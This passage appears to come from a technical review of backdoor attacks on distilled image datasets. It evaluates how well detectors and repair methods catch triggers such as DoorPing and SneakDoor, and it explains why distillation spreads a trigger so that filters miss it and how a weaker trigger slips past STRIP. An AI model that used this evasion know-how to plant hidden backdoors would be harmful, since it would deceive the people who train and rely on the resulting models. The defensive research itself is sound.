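Activation clustering reduces the features to a few dimensions and splits each class into two clusters. A clean class should split fairly arbitrarily into two clusters of similar size. In a poisoned class, the triggered images should form a small, distinct cluster, which the defender removes.

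Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the features of a class vary most. If f is an image's list of features, μ the class average and v that direction, the image's outlier score is

score = ((f − μ) · v)²

Suppose a class has 90 clean images with a value of 0 along v and 10 triggered images with a value of 5. The average is 0.5, so the clean images score 0.25 and the triggered ones score 20.25. Removing the 10 images with the highest scores therefore removes all the triggered ones.

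This method is weaker when ordinary differences between images are larger than the difference the trigger makes. SPECTRE addresses this by estimating how the clean majority varies, using statistics that a few outliers cannot distort much, and rescaling the features so that ordinary variation is equal in every direction. The triggered images should then stand out more. SPECTRE's score, quantum entropy (QUE), can combine several directions instead of using only one.

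SCAn treats an image's features as the sum of an identity, such as "airplane", and a variation, such as the angle of view. It assumes that variation follows a similar pattern in every class. For each class, it tests whether a mixture of two groups fits the features much better than a single group. It marks the class as contaminated if the test statistic is above 7.389 (e²).

Chung and colleagues also used a fifth method, STRIP, to clean the data, although its inventors designed it to check inputs to a trained model. STRIP blends a suspect image with several others and checks the model's prediction for each blend. The predictions should vary for a clean image, such as an ordinary truck, but stay on the target class for an image with a strong trigger. Because STRIP examines one image at a time, it doesn't need most images in the class to be clean, but the trigger must be strong enough to still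 affect the prediction after blending.

### Why a distilled class may have no clean majority

The first four methods are all designed for data in which a clean majority and a poisoned minority are separated in feature space. Poisoned source data are often like this, as in the earlier example, where about 9% of the airplane class carries the trigger.

Distillation can blend the two groups. In distribution matching, the synthetic images of a class only have to reproduce the class average. If the source average is μ and the n synthetic images currently have an average of m, the optimization pushes the features of every synthetic image by an amount proportional to

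(2/n)(μ − m)

Every synthetic image gets the same push, although each image's pixels respond to it differently. In the same example, DoorPing's patch raised the average of one feature from 1 to 1.81. Ten synthetic images could match that average if nine had a value of 1 and one had 9.1, or if all ten had 1.81. Equal pushes favour the second solution, in which every image carries a little of the trigger and none is an outlier.

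A trigger spread evenly across a class doesn't raise the images' spectral scores. If half the images in a class have a value of 5 along v and half have 0, the average is 2.5 and every image scores 6.25. If all of them have a value of 5, they all score 0. The whole class has shifted, but a method that compares its images only with each other can't detect the shift. Other distillation methods may spread the trigger less evenly, and neither Liu and colleagues nor Chung and colleagues measured how much of the backdoor each synthetic image carries.

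The small number of images is a separate problem. Ten images can vary around their average in at most nine directions, while a network may have hundreds of features, so any estimate of normal variation is very rough. A clustering algorithm will split ten images into two groups whether or not the groups differ in a meaningful way. Wrongly removing two images from a class of ten also discards a fifth of the data for that class.

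### DoorPing against three detectors

Liu and colleagues tested SCAn, spectral signatures and SPECTRE on DoorPing's distilled images, across their usual 16 combinations of dataset, distillation method and network, and concluded that none is a reliable defence. They are probably right about these sets, but the experiments are less informative than they appear.

SCAn did not flag the target class in any combination. It came closest on Fashion-MNIST with gradient matching and the ConvNet, where the statistic reached 7.075, just below the threshold of 7.389. Most of the other scores were below 3. Liu and colleagues report the statistic only for the target class, so it is unclear whether 7.075 is unusual for the Fashion-MNIST set. It would be a strong warning if the nine clean classes all scored around 1, and a threshold chosen for distilled sets would then catch it, but it would not distinguish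 the target class if some clean classes also scored 7.

Spectral signatures should give poisoned images higher outlier scores than clean ones. In 11 of the 16 combinations, poisoned images scored lower on average. On SVHN with gradient matching and AlexNet, for example, poisoned images averaged 4.2 and clean images 15.9. A defender who removed the highest-scoring images there would mostly throw away clean ones. In three of the other five combinations, the poisoned average was about twice the clean one, so the detector might have caught some poisoned images. The averages don't show how many poisoned or clean images it would have removed.

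All ten distilled images of the target class came from the backdoored distillation, so SPECTRE had no clean images to separate them from. Liu and colleagues therefore changed the test for SPECTRE, putting equal numbers of backdoored and clean distilled images into the target class and measuring how accurately it sorted them. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Source data | Original method, AlexNet | Original method, ConvNet | Gradient matching, AlexNet | Gradient matching, ConvNet |
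|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 60% | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| STL10 | 20% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| SVHN | 100% | 100% | 50% | 70% |

Every figure is a multiple of 10%, which would fit a test in which SPECTRE marked ten images from a set of ten backdoored and ten clean ones. If so, random marking would reach 80% or more only about once in 90 attempts. Four of the sixteen results reached that level, so SPECTRE must have been detecting a real difference in most or all of those four. All four used the original distillation method. The average was 55% with gradient matching, which produces the sets that transfer better to other networks.

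But the difference between the clean and backdoored images may not come from the backdoor. The two sets presumably came from separate distillations, and a detector may also be able to tell apart images from two clean distillations. Testing it on a mixture of images from two clean runs would have shown whether it can. The test also gives the defender a mixture of clean and backdoored images, which would never occur in practice because a dishonest provider delivers only the backdoored ones. So even the two perfect scores on SVHN do not mean that a recipient could have found the backdoor.

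### Filtering before retraining

Chung and colleagues tested detectors more practically. They applied SCAn, activation clustering, spectral signatures or STRIP to a backdoored distilled set, trained a ResNet on the remaining images, and measured its clean accuracy and the attack success rate. They ran this test three times for each trigger and each set. The table covers their optimized relax-trigger and the largest white patch that still leaves some of the picture visible. Each cell gives the attack success rate followed by the clean test accuracy, both in percent.

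| Trigger and distilled set | No filter | SCAn | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 patch, CIFAR-10, 100 images | 81.3 / 25.9 | 49.7 / 26.4 | 55.3 / 25.9 | 40.0 / 24.0 | 41.4 / 26.2 |
| 16×16 patch, CIFAR-10, 500 images | 85.7 / 34.6 | 44.2 / 33.9 | 59.6 / 32.0 | 44.8 / 30.7 | 43.0 / 28.0 |
| 16×16 patch, GTSRB, 430 images | 84.2 / 37.9 | 11.0 / 33.0 | 56.5 / 26.9 | 4.8 / 14.0 | 37.1 / 29.2 |
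| 16×16 patch, GTSRB, 2,150 images | 70.1 / 73.1 | 61.3 / 81.4 | 47.0 / 68.4 | 22.7 / 39.6 | 28.1 / 73.5 |
| Relax-trigger, CIFAR-10, 100 images | 42.1 / 26.3 | 55.6 / 27.2 | 44.6 / 26.2 | 6.0 / 21.1 | 50.3 / 25.1 |
| Relax-trigger, CIFAR-10, 500 images | 90.9 / 34.0 | 82.6 / 35.4 | 58.2 / 33.2 | 29.0 / 32.5 | 83.4 / 34.3 |
| Relax-trigger, GTSRB, 430 images | 69.1 / 37.5 | 53.7 / 36.9 | 28.3 / 23.9 | 25.1 / 13.4 | 50.5 / 30.9 |
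| Relax-trigger, GTSRB, 2,150 images | 65.3 / 75.4 | 70.5 / 82.5 | 61.8 / 65.8 | 26.0 / 40.0 | 63.8 / 72.4 |

The spectral signatures filter clearly weakened relax-trigger on CIFAR-10, although Chung and colleagues conclude that the attack evades every defence they tried. With 500 images, the filter cut the attack's success rate from 90.9% to 29.0% and lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. They count this as a failure because the remaining rate is over 30% of the original one. The attack is still dangerous at that rate. Their conclusion is fairer on traffic signs, where the same filter cut accuracy from 75.4% to 40.0%, a loss few people would accept.

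The text does not discuss the 16×16 patch, although the filters did better against it. With 100 CIFAR-10 images, all four filters lowered the average success rate by 26 to 41 points, and accuracy never fell by more than two points. But results varied widely between runs, and STRIP's average of 41.4% has a standard deviation of 40 points.

For the white patch that fills the whole picture, each run scores either 0% or 100%, so the average success rate shows how many runs succeeded. With 100 CIFAR-10 images, the rate was 66.67% after filtering with SCAn, activation clustering or spectral signatures, with a standard deviation of 47.14 points, so the backdoor worked in two of three runs each time. A drop from three successes to two is very weak evidence that a filter works, since one of three runs on 430 traffic signs also failed without any filter.

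Across the four distilled sets, the backdoor worked in 11 of 12 runs without a filter, 9 with SCAn, 5 with activation clustering, 5 with spectral signatures and only 1 with STRIP. On the set of 2,150 traffic signs, STRIP reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to zero while accuracy rose from 74.1% to 83.4%. Chung and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the traffic-sign results, much as they do from the CIFAR-10 ones, that the defences are ineffective or reduce accuracy too much.

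They also overstate how much the defences reduce accuracy. For 100 CIFAR-10 images with the full-size patch, they write that accuracy drops by over 7% with every defence except one that repairs the finished model. The four filters reduced it by 0.7 points (SCAn), 3.3 (STRIP), 3.6 (activation clustering) and 6.7 (spectral signatures), all less than 7 points. If they meant 7% of the original accuracy of 28.95%, the claim is true for the last three but not for SCAn.

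STRIP's success against the full-size patch fits the idea that a backdoor is easier to find when only a few images contain it. All triggered source images are the same white square, so KIP could perhaps store them in one or two very pale synthetic images, and removing those would remove the backdoor. Relax-trigger lets the original pictures show through, and STRIP hardly reduced relax-trigger's success rate on three of the four sets. Chung and colleagues do not report which images the filters removed, or how many, so this explanation is a guess.

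The missing counts also matter because, with a hundred images, deleting any ten might weaken a backdoor, and so might retraining alone. The accuracy figures suggest that something besides filtering changed. On the larger traffic-sign set, SCAn raised accuracy by 7 to 8 points for both triggers in the table, and it is hard to see why deleting a few distilled images would help that much. Retraining after removing the same number of images at random would have separated the effect of SCAn's selection from the effect of deletion and retraining.

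Without a filter, the ResNet classified only 23% to 35% of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. A network this inaccurate may have memorized its few training images without learning the features that separate the classes, and the detectors depend on those features. A recipient with a better-matched network might get different results.

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Chung and colleagues report how often the detectors raise a false alarm on a clean distilled set. A recipient needs that number before rejecting a set or accusing its provider. In *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation*, Liu and Du repeat the claim that both triggers effectively evade existing defences, without mentioning the cases where a filter removed most of the backdoor's effect.

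The stealthier attacks of 2026 have faced even less scrutiny of this kind. Yang and colleagues state that statistical methods cannot detect SneakDoor. The "dataset-level" defences in the main experiments of the SneakDoor and InkDrop papers are RNP, which prunes neurons from a trained model, and PDB, in which the defender plants a second, protective backdoor during training. Neither searches the distilled images for poisoned ones.

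### Defences before and during distillation

An honest party who distils data from untrusted contributors can search for the backdoor before distillation, while the triggered images are still separate from the clean ones. Activation clustering and spectral signatures were designed for data much like the source images of the airplane class, where a small minority carry the trigger. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Chung and colleagues tested detectors at this stage. SneakDoor's triggered images might be harder to find, because they make up a larger share of the target class and come from a class similar to it.

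A defender can also make the distillation less sensitive to a minority of images. In the airplane example, the patch would raise the feature's average but barely move its median, so synthetic images that matched the median would absorb little of the trigger from that feature. However, a median also ignores rare but legitimate images, such as an airplane seen from below. In 2023 Zheng and Li proposed RDM-DC, a form of distribution matching meant to resist poisoned source data. Both the SneakDoor and InkDrop papers cite it, but neither includes it in its main experiments.

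Other recent work on robust distillation, including a 2025 method by Xue and colleagues that uses curvature regularization, concerns adversarial perturbations. That method might help against SneakDoor, whose trigger seems to be partly an adversarial perturbation, but this too needs testing. The survey by Liu and Du describes several backdoor attacks on distilled sets but no detector designed for them.

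Yang and colleagues recommend using anomaly detection and certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee, during condensation. All such measures depend on an honest provider, because a dishonest one would leave them out and the buyer could not tell from the images.

A client who uploaded the source data to a distillation service can also compare the distilled images with that data. With distribution matching, the average features of each distilled class should be close to those of the same class in the source data. The client could measure the gap for each of the ten classes on a few random networks, which takes far less computation than distilling the data again. If the provider mixed relabelled images of frogs and trucks into the airplane class, the gap for airplanes should be larger than the other nine. An attacker who poisoned fewer images, or chose them from a class that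 resembles the target, would leave a smaller gap, and nobody has yet reported how small the gap can get before the backdoor stops working.

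## Testing, filtering and repairing the trained model

A recipient who finds nothing wrong with the distilled images can still search the trained network for a trigger, screen its inputs, or try to remove the backdoor from its weights. Most of these defences are designed for networks that classify ordinary photographs, as this one does. But most also require clean real images, and a recipient may have chosen a distilled set because those were unavailable.

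### Searching the model for a trigger

Neural Cleanse reconstructs possible triggers from the model. For each class c, the defender looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign clean images of every kind to that class. With f for the model, m for the mask and T for the pattern, the search minimizes

L_c = Σ loss(f((1 − m)·x + m·T), c) + λ‖m‖₁

where the sum runs over clean images x and the last term penalizes large masks. Turning every photograph into a "frog" should take a large patch, unless the model has a backdoor for frogs. The defender then compares the mask sizes of all the classes:

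anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.48 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median. The test flags a class if its mask is unusually small and its index is above 2. Suppose nine classes need masks of 80 to 115 pixels and the tenth needs only 4. With a median of 98 and a MAD of 10, the tenth class has an index of about 6.

Liu and colleagues found no index above 2 in any of their models, even with the original test set as clean data, although DoorPing's four-pixel patch should be an ideal target for this method. One possible reason is that a model trained on 100 synthetic images is easy to fool in many ways. If the other nine classes needed only 6 to 50 pixels, with a median of 20 and a MAD of 10, the four-pixel trigger would have an index of just 1.1. This can't explain every case, because a Fashion-MNIST model that classified 87% of clothes correctly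 had an index of only 1.466. The search may have missed the patch. Liu and colleagues don't report running it with the same settings on a model with an ordinary backdoor, which would have shown whether it could find one.

SneakDoor should be harder for Neural Cleanse to detect, because Neural Cleanse looks for one pattern that works on every image, while SneakDoor's trigger changes from image to image and is designed for a single source class. Yang and colleagues report Neural Cleanse indices between 0.95 and 1.91 across three datasets and four distillation methods. PIXEL, a later method that searches for the trigger in a different way, gave scores between 0.77 and 1.95. The highest scores don't necessarily mean that the backdoor was almost detected, because if the mask sizes of ten clean classes followed a bell curve, the smallest would typically lie about 1.5 standard deviations below the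 average. A fairer test would search each pair of source and target classes separately, which takes 90 searches for ten classes.

Artificial brain stimulation (ABS) is a method for finding compromised neurons. The defender sets a neuron's activation to different levels and checks whether one class's score rises sharply whatever the input. If it does, the defender builds a trigger that excites the neuron and measures how often the trigger makes the model predict that class. The method assumes that one or a few neurons can activate the backdoor.

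ABS found no suspicious neurons in any of the DoorPing models. DoorPing's attacker does optimize the patch to excite a single neuron, but that neuron belongs to a temporary network used during distillation. The recipient trains a new network, which may spread the backdoor over many neurons.

In most tests against SneakDoor, the triggers that ABS reconstructed worked on 14% to 35% of images. Yang and colleagues call the rates uniformly low, but the rate was 57% on CIFAR-10 with DataDAM, which deserved a closer look. They also list ABS as an input-level defence, but it examines the model, so their main experiments include no method that screens or cleans inputs.

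### Screening inputs with STRIP

As an input filter, STRIP applies the same blending test to each new image that the model receives. The defender measures how much the predictions vary by their average entropy

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability that the model gives to each class. If the model is certain of its answer for every blend, H is 0. If it spreads its probability evenly over ten classes, H is 3.3. The defender rejects inputs with unusually low entropy.

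Liu and colleagues tested STRIP against DoorPing, using ten images for blending. STRIP missed at most 2.4% of triggered inputs in 13 of the 16 combinations of dataset, distillation method and network, and 11% in another, on SVHN. It never rejected more than 2.3% of clean inputs. This is the best result for any defence against DoorPing.

In the other two combinations, Fashion-MNIST with gradient matching on each network, STRIP missed every triggered input. Liu and colleagues do not mention this when they describe its performance as good. STRIP also rejected no clean inputs in these tests, possibly because of the threshold, which they set from the distribution of entropy for clean inputs. If they fitted a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the cutoff for the lowest 1% would be 0.5 − 2.33 × 0.3 ≈ −0.2. Entropy is never negative, so the filter would reject nothing.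 Using the lowest 1% of the measured values instead would avoid this.

An attacker who knows about STRIP can use a weaker trigger from an earlier round of DoorPing. In one example, the attack success rate fell to about 0.767, but STRIP missed 59.5% of the triggered inputs. Liu and colleagues conclude that the attack can evade STRIP in practice.

The attack succeeds only when an input both passes the filter and fools the model, so the two rates need to be combined. Out of 1,000 triggered inputs, 767 fool the model and 595 pass the filter. The 233 that do not fool the model probably pass, since their predictions depend on the picture and vary when it is blended. That would leave 595 − 233 = 362 inputs that do both, so the filter would cut the weaker trigger's success rate from about 77% to about 36%, which is still a real threat. The filter would also reject 405 inputs, which might alert the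 defender to the attack.

STRIP did less well when Chung and colleagues tested it on a ResNet trained on their distilled sets. With 430 distilled traffic signs from GTSRB, it reduced the success rate of the 16×16 white patch from 84.2% to 50.7%. With 100 distilled CIFAR-10 images, it reduced relax-trigger's rate only from 42.1% to 36.0%. STRIP is worse at catching weak backdoors because blending can more easily disrupt them, and these backdoors were weaker in the ResNet than DoorPing's were in its models.

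Chung and colleagues also treat the loss of accuracy as a drawback of STRIP. Accuracy with the filter was close to nine tenths of the original in nearly every setting, falling from 37.9% to 34.0% in one and from 73.3% to 65.9% in another. This would happen if the filter rejected a tenth of clean inputs and each rejection counted as an error. The defender chooses the rejection rate for clean inputs, and a user might prefer a rejected input to a wrong answer.

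SneakDoor's faint perturbation might not survive blending at all, in which case STRIP would miss it. Yang and colleagues do not report testing this.

### Cleaning inputs with an autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. To make a de-noising autoencoder, the defender adds random noise to clean images and trains the network to recover the originals. The defender then passes every input through it before classification, hoping it removes the trigger along with the noise. The table shows some of Liu and colleagues' results for DoorPing. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then clean test accuracy.

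| Source data | Distillation method and network | Without autoencoder | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original method, AlexNet | 0.999 / 0.635 | 0.000 / 0.264 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Original method, ConvNet | 1.000 / 0.804 | 0.000 / 0.486 |
| STL10 | Original method, ConvNet | 1.000 / 0.371 | 1.000 / 0.283 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient matching, AlexNet | 1.000 / 0.364 | 0.013 / 0.344 |
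| CIFAR-10 | Gradient matching, ConvNet | 1.000 / 0.308 | 0.000 / 0.287 |
| STL10 | Gradient matching, AlexNet | 0.811 / 0.317 | 0.000 / 0.297 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the de-noising autoencoder reduces accuracy too much. This is true for the original distillation method, but three of the gradient-matching models lost only about two points. Liu and colleagues also cite an accuracy of 0.191 on CIFAR-10 as an example, but that figure is for a different autoencoder. Accuracy with the de-noising autoencoder was 0.264.

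The very low success rates also raise doubt about whether the autoencoder simply removes the trigger. About a tenth of the triggered test images already belong to the target class. If the trigger were gone, the model should still recognize some of those images, and at 29% accuracy, it should also misclassify some other images as the target class. A rate of exactly zero suggests that the altered patch may be pushing images towards a different class. The attacker would then no longer get the chosen answer, but the model could still be wrong. Liu and colleagues do not report the model's accuracy on cleaned triggered images, which would show whether this happens.

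The autoencoder can also raise the success rate. On CIFAR-10 with the original method and the ConvNet, it raised NaiveAttack's rate from 0.105, about the same as for a clean model, to 0.320. The reconstruction itself probably pushed images towards the target class, so the success rate alone is a poor measure of what this defence does to a trigger.

A de-trigger autoencoder learns to restore clean images from triggered ones, so the defender must already know the trigger. Despite this advantage, it usually performed worse. With CIFAR-10 and AlexNet, accuracy fell to 0.191 for the original method and 0.202 for gradient matching, with attack success rates of 0.145 and 0.282 respectively. Such losses seem avoidable, because all of DoorPing's patches occupy the same four pixels and a defender who knows where they are could paint over only that corner. The low accuracy is more likely due to a badly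 trained autoencoder than to an unavoidable trade-off.

### Neural attention distillation

Neural attention distillation (NAD) tries to remove the backdoor by retraining the suspect model, the student, on clean images under the guidance of a teacher model. Usually the teacher is a copy of the student that the defender has already fine-tuned on clean images. For each chosen layer, the defender calculates an attention map, which shows where in the image the network responds most strongly:

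A = Σ F_c²

The sum runs over the layer's channels F_c, each of which is a map of responses to some feature. The student then learns to minimize

classification error on clean images + β Σ ‖A_student/‖A_student‖ − A_teacher/‖A_teacher‖‖

where the second sum runs over the chosen layers. If the student responds strongly to a corner that the teacher ignores, the second term should weaken the response.

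The two groups who tested NAD on distilled sets got very different results. Liu and colleagues used 5% of the clean data and a clean teacher, and each of the 16 repaired models assigned every input to a single class. Accuracy was 0.100 on three datasets and 0.067 on SVHN, which is the share of zeros among its test digits. The attack success rate was 1.000 for 14 models and 0.000 for two, but these rates show only whether the single class was the attack's target.

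Liu and colleagues conclude that NAD is not an effective defence against DoorPing, but the repair must have gone wrong. For CIFAR-10, 5% of the data is 2,500 correctly labelled photographs. Training on these should not turn a model with 63.5% accuracy into one that predicts the same class for every image. The learning rate may have been too high, or the clean images may have come mostly from one class. The second explanation would fit the fact that 14 of the 16 models predicted only the target class, which would happen just once or twice if each model settled on one of the ten classes at random.

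In Chung and colleagues' experiments, NAD improved the models. The table compares it with two other defences, fine-pruning and anti-backdoor learning (ABL). Each cell gives the attack success rate, then clean test accuracy, both in percent.

| Trigger and distilled set | No defence | NAD | Fine-pruning | ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 patch, CIFAR-10, 100 images | 25.3 / 23.2 | 7.9 / 30.9 | 73.3 / 13.1 | 13.5 / 13.1 |
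| 4×4 patch, CIFAR-10, 500 images | 31.1 / 29.7 | 6.6 / 36.3 | 69.4 / 14.7 | 5.8 / 24.3 |
| 8×8 patch, GTSRB, 430 images | 47.5 / 38.9 | 0.5 / 93.7 | 33.7 / 24.7 | 11.4 / 25.5 |
| 16×16 patch, GTSRB, 430 images | 84.2 / 37.9 | 0.1 / 93.8 | 40.2 / 25.4 | 63.8 / 37.2 |
| Relax-trigger, CIFAR-10, 100 images | 42.1 / 26.3 | 21.7 / 31.6 | 33.5 / 15.9 | 73.3 / 14.0 |

On traffic signs, NAD almost eliminated the white-patch backdoors. The result for the 16×16 patch is the most convincing because that backdoor was strong before the repair, whereas the smallest patches hardly worked on the ResNet even then.

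However, the rise in accuracy from about 38% to 94% must have come from the clean traffic-sign images used in the repair, not from the 430 distilled images. Chung and colleagues do not state how many clean images they used. The repaired model is close to one trained on real data starting from backdoored weights. A recipient with that many real images could have trained a model on them directly.

NAD did worse against relax-trigger. On CIFAR-10 with 100 distilled images, it halved the success rate, though with a standard deviation of 19 points. On the smaller traffic-sign set, more than 70% of the original rate remained, so the trigger still worked on at least 48% of images. On the larger set, at least 33% remained.

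Relax-trigger may also fool clean models, so these failures may not mean that the backdoor survived. If it fools a clean ResNet 40% of the time, even a perfect repair would leave the success rate at 40%. The same problem affects the white square that fills the image, which still had a 100% success rate after NAD on the smaller CIFAR-10 set. A clean model has to assign a blank white image to some class, and that might be the target class. Chung and colleagues do not report success rates on clean ResNets, so it is unclear how much of the backdoor remained after NAD.

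### Fine-pruning and anti-backdoor learning

Fine-pruning assumes that some neurons respond to the trigger but stay inactive on clean images. The defender runs clean images through the model, removes the least active neurons, and trains the rest on clean images to recover any lost accuracy.

In these tests, fine-pruning mostly damaged the model. On CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped to between 13% and 16%, not far above guessing, and the success rate of the 4×4 patch more than doubled. A model this inaccurate may assign many images to the target class whether or not they carry a trigger. The recovery training also seems to have been weak or absent, since training on clean images as part of NAD raised accuracy to 94%. The results are therefore weak evidence of what fine-pruning could do with the same clean data.

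ABL changes the training instead of the finished model and needs no separate clean data. It assumes that a network learns backdoored examples faster than ordinary ones because the trigger is easy to learn. The defender sets aside the examples whose error falls fastest early in training, then later trains the network to unlearn them.

The assumption that a low error early in training distinguishes backdoored images from clean ones suits a large set of photographs better than a distilled set. Distillation optimizes every image to teach a network quickly, so clean images may also have a low error early on. The distilled set may also contain no clean images of the target class. If the defender sets aside 1% of a 100-image set, the method depends on a single image.

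The defenses gave inconsistent results. With 500 CIFAR-10 images, ABL reduced the 4×4 patch's success rate from 31.1% to 5.8% and lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. With 100 images, ABL raised relax-trigger's success rate from 42.1% to 73.3% and almost halved accuracy. On the larger traffic-sign set, Chung and colleagues found that both ABL and fine-pruning increased relax-trigger's success rate.

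### RNP and PDB against SneakDoor

Reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP) uses a small set of clean images to find neurons that belong to the backdoor. The defender first trains the model to misclassify the clean images, then searches for the filters it needs to classify them correctly again. The defender suspects the filters that do not help with this recovery and removes them.

In proactive defensive backdoor (PDB), the defender plants a second backdoor during training. The model learns to give a shifted label when an input contains the defender's trigger, for example "automobile" for an airplane. When the model is in use, the defender adds this trigger to every input and shifts the answer back. The method works if the defender's trigger overrides the attacker's.

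Yang and colleagues tested both on SneakDoor with fifty distilled images per class. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then clean test accuracy.

| Source data | Distillation method | No defence | RNP | PDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Distribution matching | 0.989 / 0.626 | 0.549 / 0.233 | 0.138 / 0.139 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient matching | 0.996 / 0.537 | 0.134 / 0.387 | 0.000 / 0.100 |
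| CIFAR-10 | IDM | 0.975 / 0.643 | 0.287 / 0.442 | 0.419 / 0.319 |
| CIFAR-10 | DataDAM | 0.979 / 0.591 | 0.985 / 0.575 | 0.030 / 0.066 |
| STL10 | Distribution matching | 0.973 / 0.598 | 0.063 / 0.279 | 0.043 / 0.472 |
| STL10 | Gradient matching | 0.998 / 0.565 | 0.896 / 0.396 | 0.010 / 0.115 |
| STL10 | IDM | 0.979 / 0.658 | 0.589 / 0.489 | 0.004 / 0.265 |
| STL10 | DataDAM | 0.992 / 0.532 | 0.849 / 0.496 | 0.031 / 0.129 |

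Yang and colleagues write that both defences suppress the attack but greatly reduce accuracy. This overstates how well RNP suppresses the attack. With RNP, the attack's success rate stayed at 0.76 or higher in five of the twelve cases, including four on Tiny-ImageNet. It fell below 0.15 in four cases, and in the best of these, CIFAR-10 with gradient matching, the model lost 15 points of accuracy.

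PDB reduced the attack's success rate to below 0.05 in nine of the twelve cases, but in most of them it also ruined the model. The exception is STL10 with distribution matching, where the attack almost stopped working and accuracy fell by about 13 points. A recipient who suspected a backdoor might accept that loss.

PDB's failures probably occurred because the defender has to plant a backdoor by altering a small distilled set, which attackers also failed to do when they stamped a trigger on a finished image. If the defensive trigger has no effect and the model correctly predicts "airplane", shifting the label back makes the answer wrong. This could explain why accuracy on CIFAR-10 with DataDAM was 6.6%, worse than guessing. Planting the defensive trigger during distillation might work better, but only an honest provider could do this.

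*InkDrop*, by Yang and colleagues, uses the same two defences. Its success rates seem to come from images the attacker selected, so even a high rate after a repair would not show that the trigger still works on new images.

### How much clean data a recipient has

The defences that did best differ greatly in how much clean data they need. STRIP needs perhaps a few hundred images, a few for blending and the rest for setting a threshold. Anyone who has checked a model's accuracy on real photographs already has these. A de-noising autoencoder needs more images, but they don't need labels and could come from a similar public collection. NAD needs labelled images. Liu and colleagues set aside 2,500 for CIFAR-10, which is 25 times the number of distilled images.

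A client who uploaded the source data to a distillation service has plenty of clean images, provided that nobody poisoned them first, but a collaborator who received only a condensed version of a private dataset may have almost none. A strong result for NAD is therefore of little practical use to the collaborator, and STRIP is the more realistic choice. STRIP works well against DoorPing's final trigger and gives partial protection against a weaker one.

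A clean result from Neural Cleanse, PIXEL or ABS is weak evidence that a model is safe, since none of them flagged a model known to contain a backdoor. The evidence against several repair methods is also weaker than it looks, because NAD failed to train properly in one paper, fine-pruning seems to have been run without its recovery step, and PDB may never have planted its own trigger. STRIP is best at catching strong, fixed triggers, so it should work well against the opaque square that Yang, Yan and colleagues add to finished distilled sets, but they have not yet tested it.
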